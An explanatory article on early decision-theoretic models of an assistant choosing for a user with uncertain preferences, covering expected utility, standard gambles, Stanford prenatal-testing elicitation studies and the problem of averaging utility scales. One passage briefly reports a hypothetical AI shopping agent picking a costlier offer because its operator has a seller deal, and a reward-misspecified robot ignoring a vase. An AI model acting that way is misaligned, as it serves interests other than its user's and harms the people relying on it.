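# Early formal models of an assistant that acts on its user's utility function

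## An assistant choosing on someone else's behalf

Early formal models of an assistant are mathematical descriptions of a computer program (the assistant) that makes choices for a person (the user) with only partial information about that person's preferences. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in decision analysis, which applies probability and utility to hard practical choices, began writing such models in the late 1990s. Economists, who have long studied delegation between people, call the person who delegates the principal and the person who acts for them the agent. The models represent the user's preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The problem is how the assistant should choose when it has only some of those numbers.

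Much of the mathematics in these models comes from the older theory of choice under risk, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in 1944. A reader needs only a small part of that theory to follow the models.

### Options, outcomes and expected utility

An option is something the decision-maker can choose. An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in enough detail to cover whatever the person cares about. An option may lead to several outcomes, each with its own probability.

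Suppose a user has a meeting in another city and leaves the booking to an assistant. The train is slow but certain to get her there. The flight gets her there early with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 it runs late and she misses the meeting. Early arrival is the best outcome and has utility 1, a missed meeting is the worst and has utility 0, and slow arrival has a utility in between.

The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcome utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

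EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

The rule that goes with this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The flight's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The train has only one outcome, a slow arrival, so its expected utility is the utility the user assigns to that outcome.

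| User | Expected utility of the train | Expected utility of the flight | Right booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.9 | 0.7 | Train |
| Hurried | 0.4 | 0.7 | Flight |

The train is the better booking if the user's value for a slow arrival is above 0.7, and the plane is better if it is below. Booking the plane for the patient user lowers her expected utility by 0.2, and booking the train for the hurried user lowers his by 0.3.

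Both users rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they need different tickets. An assistant that learned only the order could not choose between the two bookings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but burdened is worth 5, being wet 0 and being dry and unburdened 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4.

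Utility here measures preference, and need not track money, pleasure or self-interest. A utility function can represent a user's preference for the train whether the user likes it for burning less fuel or for its legroom.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Nothing so far explains why a person's preferences should fit this arithmetic. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies the reason, and it starts from preferences alone, with no numbers in sight. The preferences range over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lays it out, they must meet four conditions:

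- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

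A person meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. She does not need to calculate expected utilities, as long as her choices match what the calculation would give. Many people violate one of the conditions, independence, in a pair of lottery choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. No utility function can explain their two choices as expected-utility maximisation.

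The theorem also implies that if u fits a person's preferences, so does every function u′ = a·u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. With a = 10 and b = 5, early arrival becomes 15, the missed meeting 5, and the patient user's slow arrival 14. The flight is now worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, so the train still wins. A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change the advice. For example, raising the patient user's original numbers to the fourth power lowers slow arrival from 0.9 to about 0.66, below the flight's 0.7, and the advice switches to the flight. The zero and the unit of a utility function are therefore conventions, as they are on a temperature scale, but the relative size of two gaps is a fact. Because each person's unit is a convention, one person's 0.9 and another person's 0.9 have no common unit.

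The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from her preferences as well, but the travel example does not need this because the user and the assistant both accept the figure of 0.7. The only thing in doubt is what a slow arrival is worth to the user.

### The standard gamble

The zero and the unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely, so a questioner can fix them first and measure everything else against them. In a standard gamble, the best outcome, early arrival, gets 1 and the worst, the missed meeting, gets 0. The questioner then offers the user a choice between the middle outcome, slow arrival, for certain and a lottery that gives early arrival with probability p and the missed meeting with probability 1 − p.

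The user takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the certain outcome, a slow arrival, when p is close to 0. Continuity guarantees a value of p at which she is indifferent between the two. At that value the options have equal expected utility, and the lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of a slow arrival is also p. The patient user takes the lottery only if p is above 0.9, while the hurried user takes it if p is above 0.4.

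Hardly anyone can name such a probability with confidence. In *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of slides from a graduate course in Toronto, Boutilier (2014) lists this demand for precision among the main reasons for moving beyond the method. An easier form, the bound query, fixes p in advance and asks for a yes or no. People can answer it, though each answer gives less information than an exact p would. If the user prefers the slow arrival to a lottery at p = 0.5, its utility is above 0.5. If she still prefers it at 0.75 but not at 0.95, its utility lies between those two values.

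In the travel example, the flight is a gamble between the best and the worst outcome at p = 0.7. The assistant can therefore decide the booking by asking one yes-or-no question at that value, without learning the exact utility. Boutilier makes the general point that an optimal decision often requires knowing much less than the whole utility function. Much of the later work relies on this observation.

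Real problems have far more than three outcomes. A car buyer chooses among combinations of attributes such as colour, doors and engine power, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so nobody can run a gamble for each. The usual remedy is to assume that utility adds up across attributes, which requires far fewer questions. In one of Boutilier's examples, colour has weight 0.2, doors 0.3 and power 0.5. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower has the best colour, the best number of doors and a power rating of 0.7, so it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. But the additive form is right only for a person who is indifferent between any two lotteries when each attribute value has the same probability in both. It fails for a buyer who likes red cars with two doors and blue cars with four.

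### Why an assistant may serve its user badly

Suppose now that the assistant books the wrong ticket. Quite different faults could lie behind the mistake, and they call for different repairs.

The assistant may have a different goal from the user's. A human travel agent who earns a commission on flights but not on trains has a reason to book the patient user a flight, even if he knows her tastes well. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe the ideal solution as a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world so that he earns the most by serving the principal. Equal commissions on trains and flights would be a small step towards such a contract.

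Such contracts work less well when the agent has information that the principal lacks. He alone may know how burdensome an action is for him, which economists call adverse selection, or he may take actions that she cannot observe, which they call moral hazard. The best available contract then generally achieves less than perfect alignment would. Stronger incentives can even do harm. If an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, a high reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other, so a lower reward may be better.

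The problem now also arises with software that books and buys for people. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The AI system finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the system has a deal with that seller. They treat this as a failure of loyalty and distinguish it from cases where a system merely oversteps what the user meant, such as a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

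A perfectly loyal assistant can still book the wrong ticket, because it may not know what the user wants. If it puts her value for a slow arrival at 0.4 when the true figure is 0.9, it will calculate that the flight is the right choice. No commission or penalty would fix this, since the assistant is already trying to serve her and lacks only the correct number. Between people, the law covers part of the gap through implied authority. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may pick the courier himself, so long as he can reasonably believe the choice falls within the task. This relies on common sense and on the agent's liability if he goes too far. A program faces no such liability, and its information about the user's wishes must come from its designer, from data or from the user.

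The remaining fault lies in the assistant's vocabulary. If its description of the world has only two outcomes, "attends the meeting" and "misses the meeting", it values the train at 1 and the flight at 0.7, so it books the train for everybody. This happens to be right for the patient user, but the hurried user loses 0.3. Questions about attending and missing will never reveal the error, because he cares about the difference between early and slow arrival, which the assistant cannot express. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) centred their version of the principal-agent problem on this fault, in which the user and a technological artifact with few percepts and actions do not share a common frame for the problem.

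The early models mainly cover assistants that don't know the user's utility function or can't represent it. They address the first problem with distributions over possible utility functions, and the second with reward functions built to agree with the user's utility. They leave out assistants that have an incentive of their own, such as a commission.

It is debatable how far the conflict of interest disappears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a close parallel between an incomplete contract and a reward function that omits something people value. Designers may fail to think of every circumstance, judge the extra work not worthwhile, or know no technique that would capture what they mean. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore a vase in its path. It has no interests of its own, but it behaves as if it had different interests from the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield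 argue that this puts human and machine in a strategic game even if the machine is simple. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the same economic framing to the question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Most of the early models contain a single user, so "for whom" is easy to answer.

### Decisions in sequence

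Booking a ticket is one decision. Many assistants make a long series of them, each of which changes the situation for the next, and the standard tool for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history adds nothing. A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy earns the largest expected sum of rewards over time, with each later step multiplied by a further discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which has the same effect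 as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states. A traveller at the airport with a delayed flight is in one such state. Waiting and running for the train are two actions, and the value of each includes everything likely to follow from it.

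In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), unlike in an MDP, the decision-maker may not know the current state. The model adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after an action. The decision-maker keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it by the rules of probability after every step. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of the other three, which look alike. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it tries once and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for cells one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such attempt they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The belief state summarizes the whole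 past, so a policy can choose actions from it alone.

A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Stopping to ask a question delays the robot but may improve its belief state, and the best policy includes it when the improvement is worth the delay. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the reward function is known and the robot's location is uncertain. An assistant making a booking may instead know the timetable but be uncertain about the user's preferences. The same mathematics applies if the hidden part of the state is the user's utility function.

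## The user's utility function as a random variable

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposed treating the user's unknown utility as a random variable with a probability distribution, as decision theory already did with unknown events. In the travel example, an assistant that does not know whether its user is patient or hurried might give probability 1/2 to each of two values for a slow arrival, 0.9 and 0.4. When there are many outcomes, each candidate is a whole utility function, a list with one number per outcome, and the assistant holds a probability density P over such lists. A companion paper, *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000), showed how to learn P from the answers of earlier users.

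Distributions over utility functions predate the Stanford papers. Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed that utilities are normally distributed over a population and fitted the distribution to people's choices between pairs. The Stanford papers take such a distribution, which describes how people differ, and use it to represent what an assistant believes about one user who has not yet answered any questions. This is sound if, as far as the assistant can tell, the user is a random draw from the same population.

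### Acting on the mean

The assistant now faces uncertainty about what will happen and uncertainty about what the user wants. Write p_d(s) for the probability of outcome s after option d, so that the expected utility for a known u is EU(d, u) = Σ p_d(s) u(s), as before. Since u is unknown, the assistant averages this quantity over P as well:

E[EU(d, u)] = E[Σ p_d(s) u(s)] = Σ p_d(s) E[u(s)]

The last step works because expected utility is linear in u. It is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by a fixed probability. The assistant can therefore replace each unknown utility with its mean and solve an ordinary decision problem, using the same software as for a known utility function. This also works for a strategy with several steps, because a complete strategy fixes a probability for every outcome.

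The derivation needs p_d(s) to be the same for every candidate u. Suppose that travellers who dislike trains tend to turn up late at the station. The chance of a slow arrival then depends on the user's utility function, and the assistant has to average the products p_d(s)u(s) rather than the utilities alone.

If a slow arrival is equally likely to have a utility of 0.9 or 0.4, its mean utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The flight is worth 0.7 to both users, so the assistant books the flight, although no user in the example values a slow arrival at 0.65. A patient user loses 0.2 from this choice, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Booking the train would lose an impatient user 0.3, so its expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the assistant assigns probability q to the user being patient, the mean utility of a slow arrival is 0.4 + 0.5q, and the train is the better choice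 only when q is above 0.6. This threshold is higher than one half because wrongly booking the train loses more utility than wrongly booking the flight.

An assistant that was certain of the value 0.65 would book the same flight, with no expected loss. The spread of the distribution doesn't affect the booking, but it indicates how much the assistant could gain by asking. Averaging 0.9 and 0.4 also assumes that the two users' numbers share a common unit, which is open to doubt.

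### Testing in pregnancy

Chajewska and her colleagues tried their methods on a much larger decision, from a model that Stanford Medical Informatics had built to advise pregnant women on prenatal diagnosis. The simplified version covers one condition, Down's syndrome, whose probability rises with the mother's age. The woman first chooses between chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis and no test. After seeing any result, she decides whether to end the pregnancy. CVS is more accurate than amniocentesis and can be done earlier, but it carries a higher risk of miscarriage.

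Five attributes describe an outcome: the test (three values), whether the fetus is affected (two), whether and how the pregnancy was lost (three), what the woman knew about the fetus (three) and whether she has a later successful pregnancy (two). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. After removing impossible and very unlikely ones, Chajewska and Koller counted 66, while Chajewska, Koller and Parr put the number above 70. A program solves the model by working backwards. It finds the better choice at the second decision for each possible test result, then averages over the results to find the best test. When the utility function is uncertain, the program does the same calculation with mean utilities.

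Clinicians had often used a single "universal" utility function for all patients. In this model, the probabilities depend only on the mother's age, so if all patients have the same utilities, the advice can change only with age. In practice, it became a recommendation of prenatal testing for all women above 35.

Studies of pregnant women give good reason to doubt this shortcut. Grobman, Dooley and colleagues (2002) surveyed 186 women for *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*. The utility the women assigned to a miscarriage averaged 0.76 ± 0.31, a very wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Decision Analysis of Prenatal Testing for Chromosomal Disorders*, Harris, Washington and colleagues (2001) found that a woman's best course of action depended much more on her preferences than on the probability of any testing outcome. Testing had the higher expected value from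 age 30 when they counted only miscarriage and chromosomal abnormalities, and at every age when they used a comprehensive list of outcomes.

The same shortcut appears in the training of reward models, which predict how much people will prefer an AI system's outputs. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares ignoring differences between users during training to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences.

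Interviewing each patient about every outcome was hardly practical. Kuppermann, who collected the utility data for the Stanford work, told Chajewska and Koller that interviewers got through about ten outcomes an hour, so 66 outcomes would take more than six hours. Practitioners also reported that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions, as people tired.

### Sorting users into groups

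Two years earlier, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues at Stanford had tried to shorten the interview without using a probability density. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998), they divided a database of women's utility functions into groups and asked a new user only enough questions to place her in one. She then received the advice that suited a representative member of that group.

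The difficulty is to decide which utility functions are alike. Comparing them number by number gives too much weight to outcomes that hardly ever happen. The team instead measured utility loss, the amount a user loses by following the strategy that is best for somebody else:

UL(u, v) = EU(best strategy for u, u) − EU(best strategy for v, u)

In the travel example, the patient user loses 0.2 with the hurried user's ticket, and the hurried user loses 0.3 with the patient user's ticket. The distance between them is the average of the two losses, 0.25. Two users who value a slow arrival at 0.71 and 0.99 are at distance zero, because the train is right for both. The program started with each utility function in its own group and repeatedly merged the closest groups.

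Of the 70 utility functions in the database, 55 had no missing values. Each assigned a number to 22 outcomes. The model allowed 18 sensible strategies, but only four were best for any woman in the database at any age tested. The program then built a decision tree to classify new users with yes-or-no questions that compared two outcomes or compared one outcome with a fixed lottery. The tree needed at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old.

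The errors were low for the younger ages and higher at 45. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues suggest that this may be because outcomes that are rare for younger women become more likely at 45, so small differences in utility can change the best strategy. The method also does not indicate when a placement is doubtful. Once the questions end, it treats the representative's utilities as the user's own and does not bound her possible loss. A probability density over the user's utilities includes that uncertainty in the calculation.

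### Breaking the utility function into parts

A density over 66 utilities has far too many parameters to estimate from a small study. Even a single Gaussian, the multi-dimensional form of the bell curve, would need 66 means and 2,211 variances and covariances. The number falls sharply if the utility function is a sum of functions that each depend on a few attributes.

In the additive form, as in Boutilier's car example, each attribute contributes separately. Chajewska and Koller allow a more general form, in which groups of attributes contribute together and the groups may overlap. Take four attributes A, B, C and D with three values each, which gives 81 outcomes, and suppose that

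u = u₁(A) + u₂(B, C) + u₃(C, D)

The function needs 17 parameters instead of 81: one constant, two for each of the four attributes, and four for each of the two interactions. A fully additive function would need nine. For the prenatal model, Chajewska, Koller and Parr split the utility function into three parts, which takes 27 numbers instead of 108.

Forcing the additive form on a user whose attributes interact can reverse her preferences. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, imagine a person who assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. She always prefers health to illness and wealth to poverty, but her utilities are not additive. A lottery with a quarter chance of each outcome is worth 2 to her, while a coin toss between having both and having neither is worth 2.5, although both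 gambles give her a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth. An additive function cannot represent the extra value she places on having the two together.

The additive function closest to her numbers, by least squares, assigns 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5 to the four outcomes. An assistant using it would value the coin toss at 2 and the certain outcome, health without wealth, at 2.5, so it would choose the certain outcome. The toss is worth 2.5 by her own numbers, and the certain outcome only 2.

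Such interactions are common in the prenatal case. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues point out that a woman who has had a miscarriage will usually want to conceive again, but that this can't be assumed of a woman who has not had one. Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997), in *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, tested the problem by collecting scores from 121 pregnant women for single events and for sequences of events. A woman's scores for the single events did not easily predict her score for a sequence. With one of the two rating methods, regression predicted average scores reasonably well, explaining 85% and 82% of the variation under two ways of fixing the scale. A decomposition that works for a population's averages can therefore fail for the individual user an assistant serves.

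Overlapping groups can represent such interactions, but users can't easily say which groups are right for them. For instance, the utility of "accurate knowledge" has little meaning unless one knows what happened to the pregnancy. Some overlapping structures also have no simple independence property that an interviewer could test. Chajewska and Koller therefore looked for the structure in many people's answers.

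### Learning the density from other people

The model treats the population as a mixture of several types of user. Each type has a share of the population and its own way of splitting up the utility function. Within a type, a list of weights w describes a person's utilities, and these weights follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The person's stated utilities equal those implied by her weights plus random error, since people answer questions about their utilities imprecisely. The overall density is a mixture of Gaussians, which, unlike a single Gaussian, can have several peaks.

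The database contains only the stated utilities, so a learning program has to estimate both the types and the weights, which it does with a standard procedure called expectation-maximization. The program starts with a guess about the types and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type, along with her likely weights. It then re-estimates every type's share, mean and covariance, counting each person in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. People who answered only some of the questions can stay in the database.

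The program runs a second search to find the structure. It adds an attribute to one part of a type's utility function, removes one, or starts a new part, then relearns the parameters. It keeps changes that make the data more probable under the model, after allowing for complexity.

The learned density also helps to correct a new user's answers. For a user of a given type, the most probable weights minimise

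(1/2σ²) ‖Aw − u‖² + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)

where u is the list of her stated utilities, A converts weights into utilities and σ² is the variance of the errors. The first term penalises weights that do not fit her answers, and the second penalises weights that are unusual for her type. If there is only one utility to estimate, the solution is a weighted average of her answer and the population mean. The noisier people's answers are, the more the mean counts.

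Chajewska and Koller tested the method on the 51 women, out of 70, who had completed the whole prenatal interview. Each had given utilities for 22 outcomes in two ways, by the standard gamble and by marking a position on a visual scale. The two ways are known to produce very different numbers, so the researchers treated the results as separate databases. They tried models with one, two and three types, and the best model for both databases had three. Models whose types had different structures scored higher than models with a shared structure. Some of the links were easy to understand, such as the one between losing a pregnancy and the chance of a later pregnancy.

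They warned that the database was too small to reveal the true structure, and their tests on artificial data support the warning. These tests used three attributes and 12 outcomes, so the researchers knew the right answer in advance:

| Artificial population | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One type, additive | At most 2 | Correct structure |
| One type, two overlapping parts | 100 to 750 | Correct structure |
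| One type, no independence | 200 to 500 | Correct structure |
| Two types | 10 to 100 | Always one additive type and one with no independence, whatever the truth |
| Two types | 1,000 to 5,000 | Correct, or wrong about one attribute in one part |

The program succeeded quickly with the additive population because it has a built-in preference for simple structures. The two-type results matter more for the prenatal study, because its sample of 51 lies in the range where the program always reported two different structures, even if the types shared one. The study is therefore weak evidence that utility functions decompose differently for different kinds of women. Correcting individual answers worked better. In artificial populations with known weights, estimates that used the learned density had smaller errors than estimates from the answers alone, and the errors fell faster as the training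 sample grew.

### A user unlike the population

All these methods assume that new users resemble the people in the database. Suppose nine in ten earlier travellers were hurried and the rest were patient. The mean utility of a slow arrival is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the assistant books the flight for everybody. The average loss is only 0.02, but it falls entirely on the patient users, who lose 0.2 each.

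A patient user may not get the right ticket even after stating her utility, though hurried users get theirs without answering anything. Suppose the assistant models the population as a single Gaussian with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.15, which matches the spread of the nine-to-one mixture, and that answers have errors with the same standard deviation. If she says 0.9, the assistant gives her answer and the population mean equal weight and estimates her utility as (0.9 + 0.45)/2 = 0.675. That is below 0.7, so it books the flight again. If she independently gives the same answer a second time, the estimate rises to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45)/3 = 0.75 and the assistant books the train.

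A mixture works better for her. If the assistant allows for two types of traveller, with values of 0.4 and 0.9, her first answer raises the probability that she is patient from 0.1 to about 0.97. The mean becomes 0.88, so the assistant books the train. This works only because the database contained enough patient travellers for the program to find the type.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr had too little data for a mixture, so their experiment used a single Gaussian in which the utilities of different outcomes were uncorrelated. They avoided the failure above in a different way, by treating every yes-or-no answer as certain. If the user says she prefers a slow arrival to the lottery at 0.7, her answer rules out every utility below 0.7 for that outcome. They learned the density from four fifths of the 51 women, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups. After a short series of questions,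 the average utility loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the mother's age, but the worst loss for any woman was 0.28, at least seven times the average for her age group. A stricter rule for when to stop asking lowered the average to between 0.001 and 0.015 and the worst to 0.087.

Those figures cover unusual women within the studied population, but no women from outside it. Everyone in the database had come to a counselling session at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, and none had yet decided which test to have, if any. Women who had already ruled out testing are probably missing from it. Their absence may matter a good deal, because in the survey by Grobman and colleagues the wish for prenatal diagnosis was the only factor associated with preferring a miscarriage to the birth of an affected child.

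Chajewska and Koller suggest that when a user's answers are very improbable under the learned density, the assistant should ask more questions to make sure that she made no error. But a slip caused by fatigue can look the same in the data as a sincere but rare preference. Neslo and Cooke note that observation can bring people's probabilities together, but no such mechanism exists for their utilities. An unusual user therefore has no reason to move towards the average. Repeating a question can help distinguish a slip from a rare preference, since a random slip is unlikely to recur.

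Recent work still depends on the same condition. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) state explicitly in *Agentic-Priors* that data from earlier users give an informative starting point when the new user shares that population's preferences and faces a comparable task. For new services without such data, they ask a large language model to estimate a user's trade-offs, such as what she would pay to save an hour of travel. Across seven datasets, by a measure that rewards accurate probabilities, the resulting prior was as informative as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. On most datasets it was nearly as good when the language model was given no information about the individual user, so it mainly describes the typical user. When they also asked the language model for plausible ranges, they had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from a user's choices. Such an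 overconfident prior is most harmful to users whose preferences are far from its centre.

Tests of such systems do not always include people with unusual preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns which preferences tend to occur together from complete profiles of simulated users, then questions new ones. Its answers scored 80.8% for matching users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. However, to keep the statistics valid, they had removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about. *PAFO* (2026) measures how far other users agree with each person's preferences and reports results separately for the 15% with the least agreement.

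## Whether candidate utility functions can be averaged

An assistant that averages utilities of 0.9 and 0.4 from two candidate utility functions to get 0.65 assumes that both are on the same scale. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) asked when such an average makes sense. The expected expected utility of a decision d, E[EU(d, u)], averages over outcomes and then over utility functions u. Boutilier warned that decisions based on it are sensitive to exactly how each utility function is represented.

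### The objection

The objection has four steps:

1. A person's preferences determine her utility function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.
2. The assistant can therefore rescale one candidate utility function and leave the others alone, without changing any candidate's preferences.
3. Rescaling one candidate can change which option has the highest average.
4. The assistant's choice may therefore depend on a convention that has nothing to do with the user.

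The first step follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the travel example illustrates the third. Suppose the user is equally likely to be patient or hurried, and the assistant doubles every value in the patient candidate function. Under that function, early arrival is now worth 2, a slow arrival 1.8 and a missed meeting 0.

| | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried candidate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
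| Patient candidate | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Patient candidate, doubled | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average of hurried and doubled patient | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The patient candidate still ranks the train above the flight, and it ranks gambles the same way as before. But the assistant, which booked the flight under the first scale, now books the train.

A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. If candidate k has probability P_k, and the assistant multiplies its utilities by a_k and adds b_k, the average for option d becomes

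Σ P_k EU(d, a_k u_k + b_k) = Σ P_k a_k EU(d, u_k) + Σ P_k b_k

The last sum is the same for every option, so the added constants can't affect the choice, but the multipliers can, because each has the same effect as changing the candidate's probability. Doubling the patient candidate's numbers is equivalent to raising her probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and the train becomes the better booking above 0.6. With even odds, any multiplier above 1.5 on her numbers changes the ticket. If nine in ten travellers were hurried, the multiplier would have to be above 13.5.

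The user's answers to standard gambles cannot determine the multiplier. Each gamble compares outcomes on one candidate's scale, so a patient user gives the same answers whether her utilities run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2. Her answers may show that she is patient, and once the assistant is sure of that, the multiplier no longer matters. Until then, the assistant needs some other way to put the candidates on a common scale, a step called calibration.

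### When an average makes sense

A year earlier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Boutilier had averaged over utility functions himself, giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0 under every candidate. In a footnote, he concedes that this averaging is "not unproblematic" and needs certain calibration assumptions, and he advises readers who are worried about this to think of utility as expected monetary value or some other surrogate. The 2003 paper returns to the foundational axioms of decision theory and examines when averaging leads to sensible decisions.

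The axioms support averaging in the travel example, given some further assumptions. Suppose that early arrival is best and a missed meeting worst under both candidates. A patient user is indifferent between a slow arrival and a lottery that gives early arrival with probability p = 0.9 and a missed meeting otherwise. For a hurried user, p = 0.4. By the independence axiom, the assistant can replace the slow arrival with the matching lottery under each candidate.

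Booking the train is then equivalent to a two-stage lottery. A fair coin toss determines which kind of user she is, and a second draw gives her early arrival with probability 0.9 or 0.4, depending on the toss. Her overall chance of early arrival is 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the flight under either candidate. An assistant that maximises her chance of the best outcome therefore books the flight, and averaging on the 0-to-1 scale involves the same comparison.

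This argument assumes that the user satisfies the axioms and that the assistant does too, in its own preferences over the two-stage lotteries. It also assumes that the assistant regards the difference between early arrival and a missed meeting as equally important whichever candidate is correct. An assistant that used the doubled scale, giving the difference twice as much weight for a patient user, would still satisfy the axioms, because "early arrival for a patient user" and "early arrival for a hurried user" can count as separate outcomes.

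The average is therefore meaningful if the assistant can identify two outcomes whose difference matters equally under every candidate utility function. The assistant scales each candidate so that this difference equals 1, and any later rescaling must multiply them all by the same factor. The two outcomes need not be the best and the worst.

The user herself may also be uncertain about her utility function, for example if she has never taken a long train journey. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops a theory for this case that goes back to Cyert and DeGroot. He argues that if she accepts the traditional axioms, she should maximise her expected utility over what her preferences may turn out to be. He still devotes a section to constructing commensurable utilities, which share a common scale. However, she can at least consider gambles whose value depends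 on what she will like and decide for herself how much each possibility matters, whereas an assistant has to make that judgment for her.

### Testing the 0-to-1 scale

Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst outcome to 0 is a convenient way to calibrate, but it requires every candidate utility function to have the same best and worst outcomes. That is plausible for a traveller with an important meeting, but less so in prenatal testing, where the survey by Grobman and colleagues found that some women preferred a miscarriage to the birth of an affected child and others did not. If those are the two worst outcomes in the model, the candidates have no common zero. An assistant could still rescale each utility function to run from 0 to 1, but the unit would then be the difference in utility between one pair of outcomes for some women and a different pair for others.

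Even when the best and worst outcomes are the same under every candidate, the gap between those outcomes may matter more under one candidate than under another. Suppose a patient user would pay up to $200 to turn a missed meeting into an early arrival, and a hurried user would pay up to $100. If the assistant measures utility in dollars, the train is worth $180 to the patient user and $40 to the hurried one, an average of $110. The flight is worth $140 and $70, an average of $105. The train has the higher average in dollars and the flight has the higher average on the 0-to-1 scale, although both scales describe the same preferences between the tickets.

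The 0-to-1 scale also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. Suppose she adds a night stranded at the airport, which neither ticket can lead to. On the old scale, its utility is −0.25 for the patient candidate and −1.5 for the hurried one. It is now the worst outcome for both, so the assistant moves it to 0 and compresses the rest of each scale to fit.

| Utility on the new scale | Patient | Hurried | Average |
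|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow arrival (train) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Missed meeting | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Night at the airport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the flight | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The assistant switches to the train because of an outcome that cannot happen. The new scale shrinks the hurried candidate's utilities more than the patient candidate's, so the patient candidate's now count for twice as much relative to the hurried candidate's as they did before. The candidates agree on the best and worst outcomes both before and after the change, so agreement alone can't justify the scale. The designer needs a reason to think that the difference between the two chosen outcomes is equally important under every candidate.

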